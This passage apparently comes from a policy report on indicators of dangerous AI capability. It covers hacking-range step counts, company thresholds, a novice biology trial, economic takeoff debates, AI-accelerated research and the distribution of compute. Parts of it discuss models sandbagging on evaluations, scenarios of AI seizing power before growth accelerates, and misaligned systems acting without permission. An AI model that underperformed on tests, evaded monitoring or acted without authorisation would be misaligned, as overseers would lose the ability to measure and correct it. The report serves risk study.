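| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 97% | 20.1 | 38% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

If a model has a 90 percent chance of completing each step of the attack, there is about a 70 percent chance that all ten attempts fail. A tester who counts only finished attacks would probably report that the model can't carry out the attack, and might report two models later that the newer one usually can. Counting completed steps would show the models getting closer to finishing.

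The table suggests that a model averaging 16 steps, half the total, is more than halfway to being able to finish the attack. On this formula, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps corresponds to a failure rate of 4.7 percent per step, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 to a rate of 2.4 percent. That improvement should have raised the share of finished attacks from about 21 to 46 percent, but the actual shares were 0 and 30 percent. Ten attempts are too few to draw firm conclusions from the difference, but some of the later steps may be harder than the early ones.

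A real attacker can often retry a failed step. If a model succeeds at a step 90 percent of the time and gets one independent second try, it completes the step 99 percent of the time and finishes 72 percent of its attacks instead of 3 percent. Retries may be part of the reason models in AISI's range were still making progress at 100 million tokens. But the range has no defenders. If defenders notice the first failed step and shut the attacker out, the model gets no second try and again finishes 3 percent of its attacks.

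### Which measure gave warning?

AISI had published step counts in March 2026, a month before it reported on Mythos Preview. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average had risen from 1.7 steps for a version of GPT-4o released in August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. These counts showed that models were getting closer to finishing the range, but not how soon one would. A straight line through the two averages reaches the full 32 steps in early 2030, but Mythos Preview first finished the range in the spring of 2026, with ten times the token budget.

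AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, much as METR does for software, but at an 80 percent success rate. It allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare old models with new ones. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

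Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 went well beyond both trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. At one doubling every 4.7 months, that would have grown to about 40 minutes by the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview completed every attempt at all six of the tasks that take people more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and on the last one too once AISI removed the token limit. AISI could no longer tell how far the models' horizons extended, because it had no tasks longer than these. Six tasks are also a weak basis for a trend, and AISI had timed few people on them.

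The next table shows what the other measures could have told an official at about the same time.

| Measure | Before Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Largest known run: Grok 4, July 2025 | Anthropic has not published a figure |
| Epoch's index | Leading score rising about 14 points a year | Two or three points in the two months after Opus 4.6, if it followed the trend |
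| METR's 50% horizon | 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 | At least 16 hours, added in May |
| Expert capture-the-flag | No completions before April 2025 | 73% |
| 32-step attack | 16 steps for Opus 4.6, none finished | 22 steps, 3 of 10 finished |

Outsiders got no specific warning about Mythos Preview from its training compute, because Anthropic did not publish the figure. Publishing it would probably not have helped much, because a figure far above the European limit would have put the model in a group with dozens of others, most of which could not take over a network.

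METR's result for Mythos Preview came a month after the announcement and was only a lower bound. However, METR's earlier results indicated how fast abilities were growing. AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80 percent horizon for software had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, even with Mythos Preview excluded. That is close to AISI's own estimate for hacking, so an official who followed only METR's chart would have forecast the pace about as well as one who used AISI's estimate.

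That official needed somebody to test the next model on a network to learn what it could break into, because this could not be predicted from the general trend. AISI ran such a test on Mythos Preview before Anthropic deployed it, which was early enough to inform a decision about who should get access, but too late for a decision about whether to train it.

### From High to Critical in seven months

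OpenAI's own tests gave some warning before its first High rating for hacking. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. In December OpenAI began planning as though every new model might reach High. On 5 February 2026 it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for hacking.

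There was less notice before a model reached the Critical level. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, its then-unreleased model. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

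That conclusion came a little less than seven months after the first High rating but only 25 days after the first public warning about Astra, and by August the model already existed. OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not specified any when it wrote the rule in April 2025, so it had to specify them while the model was on hold. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework.

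Astra's rating is stronger evidence of strategic significance than a completed attack on AISI's range, because the rating concerns hardened systems. But it is based largely on OpenAI's own evaluations and judgement.

### Novices in a laboratory

A simulated computer network can be a good copy of a real one, since both are made of software. Biology is harder to test because somebody has to do the work by hand. Even if a model answers every question about growing cells correctly, the person it advises may still contaminate the dish.

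*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues in February 2026, reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use AI models or the internet alone. In the AI group, four people (5.2 percent) completed the main series of tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant.

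The result rules out a very large benefit from the AI models of that time, but not a moderate one. With about 76 people in each group, a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if AI raises the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 22 percent. There were some signs that the models helped. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent. Across the tasks, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also probably got further through the steps within each task, so counting only completions may have hidden some progress, as in the cyber range.

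This trial comes close to testing OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which concerns meaningful help for novices. OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent that rating in July 2025, during the trial. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The trial doesn't show that the precaution was wrong, because a small increase in the success rate could matter a great deal if enough people tried. A trial would need about 7,700 people in each group to have the same 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 1.5 percent, as in the earlier example.

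The trial also doesn't show whether newer models would help more, or whether AI would help a trained virologist. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns world-leading expertise, which no trial with novices can test. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the version of CB-2 then in force. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of its assessment, one reason was that the model misjudged how complicated an experiment should be. An expert can notice this kind of weakness while working with a model, but it is hard to design a test with a passing score for it.

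### When a model fails a test

Taking over a test network shows that a model is able to do so, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have an ability the testers didn't bring out. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came before the equipment, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack machinery. A later version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. A test result can therefore become outdated when a new version of the same model is released.

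Testers often use weaker elicitation (the prompting, tools and budget used to bring out an ability) than a determined attacker would. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that some of its early tests did not let the model reason in steps, or make several attempts and keep the best. Anthropic judged the risk that it had badly underestimated the models to be low, but it began to track such gaps.

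Developers can respond by testing models more thoroughly. Google tries to use the kinds of tools and the amount of inference compute that people are likely to combine with the model in practice. This makes results harder to compare. AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens so that its trend line stays consistent, even though it knows that this understates what models can do, and it allows up to 40 times as many tokens on the ranges. A government needs both kinds of test, since tests with a fixed limit show how fast models are improving and tests with more compute give a better idea of what an attacker could do today.

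Developers can also leave a safety margin, but they have to know how large to make it. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold margin, measured by scaling, between the level of ability the tests detect and the dangerous level. In 2024 the company admitted that one set of tests had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because rushed tests were worse. An ability that doubles every 4.7 months grows 2.4-fold in six months, so an alert would have to allow for at least that much growth, and possibly more, since Mythos Preview exceeded the trend.

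A model might also detect a test and perform below its ability. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and lists it as a subject for research. It plans to find a testing method that overcomes the problem or else assume a cautious upper limit for the model's real ability. Testers can also train a copy of the model on similar tasks, which should recover some of the missing ability. None of these methods is certain to work, and a cautious upper limit could put harmless models over the threshold.

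When a model passes a test, it matters less whether the model recognized that it was being tested. AISI told Mythos Preview to attack a network, and the model would have needed the skill to take it over even if it knew the network was fake. Such a test does not show whether the model would attack anyone without instructions. This limitation matters a great deal if the danger is the model acting on its own, but little if the danger is a human attacker who has got around the safeguards and can give the instructions.

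### Who decides?

All three companies decide for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic has said the same about its threshold for AI research, and finds it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model has crossed that threshold.

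Developers know their models best and can test them long before anyone else. But they lose money if a result delays a release, and they can change the threshold. In May 2026 Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold, which had referred to significant help for teams such as moderately resourced ones backed by experts. It now covers models that can take the place of world-leading specialists. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic considers this a clarification, and the new wording may well describe the danger better. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a model that passes under the new wording would have failed under the old one.

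Such changes are common. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, its ninth version in less than three years. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts four versions of Google's framework since May 2024. The consequences of crossing a threshold can also change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, though it says it remains free to pause.

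Outside testing is the obvious remedy, and the companies have accepted some of it. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. OpenAI promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. Outside testers still depend on the developer for the right version of the model, enough access and enough time. AISI's results for Mythos Preview changed considerably when AISI received a newer version.

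In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies share thresholds based partly on a much more general measure. Its *People must remain in control of the future* favours perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the pre-training loss. A perplexity of 7 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. In the earlier scaling-law example, a hundred times the compute would lower perplexity from 7.0 to 6.1.

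Measuring perplexity does not require choosing the right dangerous task, but it has other problems. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from reasoning in steps. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. No known value of perplexity corresponds to the ability to take over a network or design a pathogen, so OpenAI would use it only alongside other evaluations. For the first shared threshold, OpenAI suggests asking whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. It says this monitoring has become harder as models have grown more capable.

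## Do research speed and economic growth show a turning point in time?

Companies and governments test what a model can do before most people have used it. They could also measure what changes once people use it, such as how fast the economy grows or how quickly researchers make discoveries. A company cannot fake growth in the world economy by rewording a threshold. These measures also count only abilities that work in practice. A model that writes good code in a test but needs constant correction in an office adds little to output. The drawback is that effects appear late.

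### Doublings of world output

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a "slow takeoff" in 2018 in terms of economic growth. World output, the value of everything people produce, would double over four years before it first doubled in one year, and over eight years before it first doubled in two. At 3 percent growth a year, output takes 23 years to double. Doubling in eight years requires 9 percent annual growth, and doubling in four requires 19 percent, so in a slow takeoff economists would see extraordinary growth before the fastest doublings. Christiano considers output a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still saw about a one in three chance of a fast takeoff.

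A takeoff that is slow by Paul Christiano's definition can still happen within a few years. According to AI Impacts, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, and moderate if it takes months or years. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* imagines an economy in which AI can replace any worker and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, AI output might go from 1.2 to 3.7, 11, 33, 100 and 300. Total output then grows by about 2 percent in the first year, followed by 7, 20, 50 and 100 percent. It almost doubles in the four years before the final one, and ordinary growth in human output would supply the rest. This counts as a slow takeoff because output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Yet growth rises from 7 to 50 percent in two years, and governments often take longer than that to pass a law.

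Economic output can also understate how capable AI has become. If AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper and doesn't change the price of the other half, a basket of goods that cost $100 now costs $55. If AI instead makes the first half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50, which is less than 10% below $55 even though the AI is far more capable.

In Yudkowsky's main view, growth stays at about 5 percent a year, with no boom, until a misaligned AI suddenly kills everyone.

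### Two delays

Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that the point of no return might well come before growth accelerates. AI would cause both, but they might require different abilities, and each would take time to follow once AI had the abilities it required. For example, AI able to transform industry might arrive in 2030 and take six years to speed up growth, while AI able to win a political struggle might arrive in 2033 and take one year to win it. The point of no return would then come in 2034 and growth would accelerate in 2036, even though the AI able to transform industry arrived first. Different numbers could reverse the order, and Kokotajlo accepts that growth might accelerate first. He claims that nobody should expect the two dates to coincide without a reason.

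He gives several reasons why the economic delay might be longer. Companies have to design new products, test them, build factories and compete with established firms that have already paid for theirs. A political or military struggle can end sooner, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. A company or government that dismisses the risks could use its systems to win the argument about safety, so the struggle need not involve an AI with its own goals. Research tools might also improve so quickly that much more powerful systems exist before the early ones raise growth above 3 percent.

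In another of his scenarios, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that can neutralise its opponents but costs too much to transform the economy, at $10,000 for each hour of thought. Output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition, even though the decisive moment came with little warning. Kokotajlo would judge a takeoff's speed by the conditions leading up to the point of no return, including whether people have learned from smaller failures, whether many are worried, and whether several projects are still competing.

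One objection is that every proxy is imperfect, and growth is at least concrete. Kokotajlo replies that he would rather have a vague definition of the right thing than a precise definition of the wrong one, and that better proxies probably exist. He agrees with critics that the market value of leading AI projects is one. Investors can respond to an ability before anyone deploys it, though they can also misjudge it.

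Another objection is that there are far more ways to be useful than to take over the world, so AI should manage some of the useful ones first. Kokotajlo replies that accelerating growth might require automating 30 percent of human tasks (the figure is a guess), and that AI able to do this could probably also do at least one of the decisive things. Even if he is right, there could be earlier signs that are visible in one industry but too small to show up in world output.

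Christiano was not persuaded, because he expects AI to shorten product development so much that companies can deploy each system widely before a substantially better one exists. The disagreement is largely about whether AI will shorten the economic delay as much as it shortens research.

### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo's historical example is the European conquest of much of the world. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans, but world output was still growing at roughly the same rate as it had since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and growth did not really pick up until about 1850. Someone watching world growth for signs of the shift in power would have noticed it about 150 years late.

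In a discussion under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a critic claimed that growth of 0.14 percent a year was already high compared with earlier history. Kokotajlo disputed the comparison and added that he had picked 1700 because growth first looked unusual then, and that the point of no return had already passed. At 0.14 percent a year, output takes about 500 years to double, so nobody alive at the time could have noticed much growth.

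The example shows that conquest can come before growth, but it is weak evidence that AI will follow the same order. Europeans won their early empires with ships and guns, and much of the later growth came from steam power and factories. AI might make both conquest and growth possible within a few years of each other. The order also depends on which conquests one counts, because Britain began to conquer India in 1757 and Europeans took most of Africa after 1880, when growth was well under way. A world average also hides what was happening in the conquering countries, whose shipping and overseas trade might have given much better warning. Kokotajlo himself advises against relying heavily on the analogy.

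### What AI could do and what people use it for

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured takeoff speed by estimating the time between AI that could "readily" automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson chose this measure over growth rates, which are easier to measure, because he thought bottlenecks might limit or delay the effect on output even if capabilities grew explosively.

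Davidson's median guess for this capability takeoff was three years. He expected the impact takeoff, in which people put AI to work, to take about ten years to go from 20 percent to more than 95 percent of tasks, if the systems do what their makers intend. Firms would need time to reorganise, some workers would resist, and many people would be reluctant to let AI make important decisions. If the systems have other goals, Davidson expects the impact takeoff to be faster than the capability takeoff, because at some point they would act without permission. Slow growth therefore doesn't guarantee safety, since it may only reflect human caution that a system will soon be able to bypass.

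Davidson estimated about a 15 percent chance that when an AI system first became able to disempower humanity, AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy. He put world output at about $100 trillion, so $3 trillion is roughly a year of ordinary growth. He therefore expected AI to have a visible economic effect before that point, though he called this estimate especially shaky.

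AI research should show a change before the economy does. Davidson thought that AI able to do 20 percent of all cognitive tasks might already have automated most tasks in AI research, where the company that builds a system also decides how to use it.

### Thresholds for the pace of research

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra proposes measuring the speed of research in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robotics. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year once AI could do all their intellectual work. This is closer to strategic significance than economic output is. If a six-month lead in AI gave one country weapons centuries ahead of everyone else's, that country would probably have a decisive strategic advantage. On the fastest view of takeoff, however, physical technology would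 hardly change while AI improved itself in software, and then centuries of inventions would arrive within months, so trends in things like battery prices would give no warning.

AI companies have set thresholds for the pace of AI research. Anthropic's threshold refers to a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, so that two years' worth of progress takes one year. The framework OpenAI published in 2025, and began to rewrite in August 2026, defined its Critical level partly as sustaining, for several months, a pace at which a generational improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) used a threefold acceleration, in which a year's progress at the earlier pace takes four months.

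Waiting to confirm a threshold of this kind leaves much less time to respond to it. Six months at double speed produce a year of progress at the earlier rate, and three months at five times the speed produce fifteen months of it. A company that waits that long before deciding to act will base its decision on systems that are already a year or more of progress out of date.

Faster progress also does not show that AI caused the speedup. Epoch AI, for example, attributes the acceleration of 2024 to reasoning models. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) tries to separate self-amplifying progress from other fast progress with a "reproduction number". This number compares how strongly AI speeds up its own development with how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, each improvement has a growing effect on later ones, much as in Fermi's pile above *k* = 1. A system can pass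 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be fast while the number is below 1.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index based on its internal records, including Slack messages. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point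 as 1 percent in March. AI either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90 percent of the work, but it did not work fully autonomously in any of it.

The share of work done by Claude rose very steeply, but that share does not measure how fast research is going. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If another 64 percent of the work also went twice as fast, research would go 2.4 times as fast. The same index is therefore compatible with a pace well below Anthropic's threshold or somewhat above it. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

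Other evidence from Anthropic is just as hard to convert into a rate of progress. Its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. METR's *Notes* reports Thomas Kwa's argument that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. But a company whose researchers are twice as productive does not necessarily progress twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now writes so much code that human review has become the bottleneck.

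Anthropic has reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, while the redacted METR study of November 2026 suggested that AI might already be causing one. The two may cover different months. METR had also criticised the reasoning in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that research could accelerate substantially before AI has fully automated it, and doubted that surveys of Anthropic's staff give accurate figures.

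### Asking workers and counting discoveries

METR (2026) tried to improve on other surveys by asking 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April, how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. When METR asked about speed instead, the median was 3 times. The answers about value and speed differ partly because AI changes which tasks people do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but without AI they wouldn't have thought it worth building.

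Even the lower figures may be too high. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR examined seven people in the new survey who claimed gains of at least tenfold. It could inspect public work by only two, and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer.

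Trials can instead underestimate how much AI helps. When METR (2026) repeated its trial, in which developers had to do half their tasks without AI, 30 to 50 percent of them held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without it. Some people refused to take part even at $50 an hour. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks and people with the most to gain from AI, and METR thinks its estimate is probably too low.

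Counting discoveries avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on anyone's belief that AI helped. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected public records from three fields. Discoveries of security flaws rose most sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. Firefox disclosed 210 in 2025 and 342 in 2026 by 4 August. Mathematics had probably accelerated too, with AI helping to solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026, but METR could not find a reliable baseline. It found no clear acceleration in optimisation, where people compete to make a fixed task faster or better. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013.

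In the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed flaws rose by 45 percent compared with the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by only 10 percent. The rise in disclosures therefore does not show that attackers' power grew as much. Exploitation is more relevant to strategic significance, but it can come to light months or years after a flaw does. METR also warns that people may have spent more money looking for flaws, and that AI companies may keep their own algorithmic discoveries secret.

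Scientific papers are an even weaker guide. METR found that combinatorics submissions to a large online archive almost doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743 a month. But *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no increase since 2022 in the number of figures, tables or theorems per paper. The fastest growth was in papers about AI. More papers could mean more discoveries, or only that papers have become easier to write.

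### Can the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in the number of researchers or chips. Better algorithms affect the next discovery in two ways. They directly make further improvements easier or harder to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps with the research. In the simplest model, progress accelerates by itself if

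direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. If the direct effect is 0.4 and a 1 percent improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5 percent more capable, then a 1 percent gain in capability must speed up discovery by more than 1.2 percent. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find.

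From the available data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on Epoch's index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for AI to sustain the pace of progress without more staff or chips. In an example with round numbers, companies triple their research effort each year, and the better methods this produces add eight points to the index. If the companies then stop hiring and buying chips, those eight points must triple research productivity to make up the difference, which takes about 15 percent per point (1.15⁸ ≈ 3.06). Based on engineers' reported gains, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually raised productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, eight points would only double productivity, so progress would slow.

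The 9 percent may be too high. METR's respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. If the index rose 14 points in that year, the gain is about 3 percent per point. But many of those respondents were academics, and AI may help more inside the companies that build it. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the return has been rising, so it could still reach 15 percent. In a note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

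An acceleration could also start and then stop. If training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing, training becomes only about twice as efficient until somebody improves the other step.

The loop also requires only the abilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as opposed to the broad ones that raise output across the economy. AI research could therefore accelerate for some time without economic growth accelerating too. This could still be decisive if the skills involved carried over to finding software flaws.

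### Money, adoption and the pace of change

AI revenue shows a change much earlier than world output does because it starts from almost nothing. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, as Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). An Axios report based on unnamed sources put it near $70 billion in September 2026, which would be about 0.07 percent of a $100 trillion world economy. Revenue shows that customers will pay for AI, but it leaves out systems that companies keep for their own research.

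Adoption has risen more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), cites Census Bureau figures showing that the share of American firms using AI, measured with the same question, rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. A firm that uses a chatbot to write letters counts as much as one that has handed its programming to AI, so adoption can level off while the effects keep growing.

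| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Research that Claude leads at Anthropic | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Technical workers' estimate of AI's effect on the value of their work | 1.3 times, March 2025 | 2 times, March 2026 |
| Security flaws disclosed in OpenSSL | 6 in all of 2025 | 39 by 5 August 2026 |
| Stockfish's improvement | About 50 points a year | No acceleration |
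| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $6 billion, 2024 | Over $20 billion, 2025 |
| American firms using AI | 18% | 22%, eight months later |

An official might conclude from the first row alone that a turning point had already come, but see nothing unusual in the Stockfish or Census row alone. All six rows can be accurate because they measure different stages of the same process. Claude can lead a task months before the result goes into a new model, and a firm may take years to reorganise around that model. Reviewers, experiments and factories can each delay the next stage. Errors may still explain some of the disagreement, particularly errors in the workers' estimates.

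Different definitions make the disagreement look larger than it is. Whitfill and Cunningham note that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any help AI gives to AI research, while others reserve it for research that runs without people or for growth that is faster than exponential. It began long ago by the first definition, but by the second it had not begun at Anthropic in August 2026, since Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work.

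AI companies could resolve some of this uncertainty by publishing more. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside each company, what share of technical advances AI produced, and how research spending is divided between people, data, experiments and running models. They found no public data on the cost of running models to do research, which should rise early if AI is taking over the work.

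## When does the amount of compute itself decide who is ahead?

Every copy of an AI model takes compute to run, whether a company uses it as a researcher or an army or intelligence agency uses it for something else. Two rivals with identical models can therefore get very different amounts of work out of them, depending on how much inference compute each has.

### Counting copies

Suppose a model uses 49 billion parameters to process each token. At two operations per parameter, a token takes about 10¹¹ FLOP, so a copy of the model that writes 50 tokens a second needs about 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s. A chip rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and running at 30 percent of its peak delivers 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is enough for 60 copies. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips could run 6 million copies.

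The number of copies depends on how fast each one works. At 25 tokens a second there would be 12 million copies, but they would do no more work in total than half as many copies at 50 tokens a second. The Situational Awareness forecast assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, so a copy working at 50 tokens a second would be 30 times as fast as a person.

Memory can reduce the number of copies much further. A language model stores intermediate results for every token it has read, so it doesn't have to process the text again. If it stores 100 kilobytes per token, a copy that has read 100,000 tokens needs 10 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, and the model's parameters take up 49 of them at one byte each. The remaining 31 gigabytes fit three copies instead of 60, so the data centre can run 300,000 copies instead of 6 million. Those three copies would use only 1.5 percent of the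 chip's rated speed.

A model like DeepSeek-V3 needs even more memory because it has to store all its parameters, though it uses only a few of them on each token. Developers spread such models over several chips, which have to exchange data quickly. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that compares how well chips run models, based on their memory and the links between chips as well as their FLOP/s.

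### More labour, not more intelligence

Models of automated research often use a simple relation:

AI labour = compute × efficiency

Efficiency here means how much work of a given quality a system does per operation. If better methods halved the operations needed per token, the same chips could do twice as much work, provided they had enough memory.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord cautions that this relation describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the number of AI workers grows but their intelligence does not. He treats such models as something of a lower limit on what might happen, since the workers could also research how to make AI more intelligent. But he doubts that even unlimited compute would let current kinds of AI succeed at everything, particularly at work whose quality a computer cannot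 easily score.

Doubling the number of researchers also less than doubles their progress, because they sometimes duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. In the models Ord reviews, the speed of research is proportional to the amount of labour raised to a power λ, which is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, a country with seven times as much AI labour as its rival does research only about 2.6 times as fast.

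This problem affects routine work less, because a thousand more copies can answer a thousand more letters without interfering with each other. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi argues that if AI could do most jobs, how much inference a country could run would matter to its economy much as labour does today.

### A resource like oil

*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an article by the AI policy think tank IAPS, compares compute to oil and steel. All three are useful to armies and economies, and a few countries or companies control much of the supply. In 1941 the United States stopped selling oil to Japan, and oil shortages weakened both Japan and Germany during the war. Production of advanced AI chips is even more concentrated than oil production was then. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company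 ASML can supply.

Compute is also scarce, with demand far exceeding supply. According to IAPS, Nvidia's leading chip costs three times as much as its equivalent did five years earlier, after adjusting for inflation, and OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries.

Compute differs from oil in at least two ways. A company can rent chips on another continent and use them over the internet, but it can't burn oil that is still overseas. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a November 2026 article in a newsletter about China and technology, estimates that chips in other countries provide about a fifth of China's AI compute and about a third of its compute suitable for training the most advanced models. The work a chip does also depends on its user's methods, while a barrel of oil contains the same energy whoever buys it.

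### Who has the compute?

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimate compute by country and by owner. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much the leading developers use.

| | Share of world AI compute | What the estimate counts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | Where chips have gone since 2022 |
| China | About 10% | Where chips have gone since 2022 |
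| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% | Chips owned at the end of 2025 |
| Google alone | About 25% | Chips owned at the end of 2025 |
| Chinese companies | Just over 5% | Chips owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones |
| OpenAI | 10–15% | Chips used at the end of 2025, mostly rented |

The two figures for China differ partly because they count different things. The world's AI chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, so China's 5 percent share is about a million. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of another 660,000, which would raise China's share to about 8 percent. The true number of smuggled chips could be less than half or more than double that estimate.

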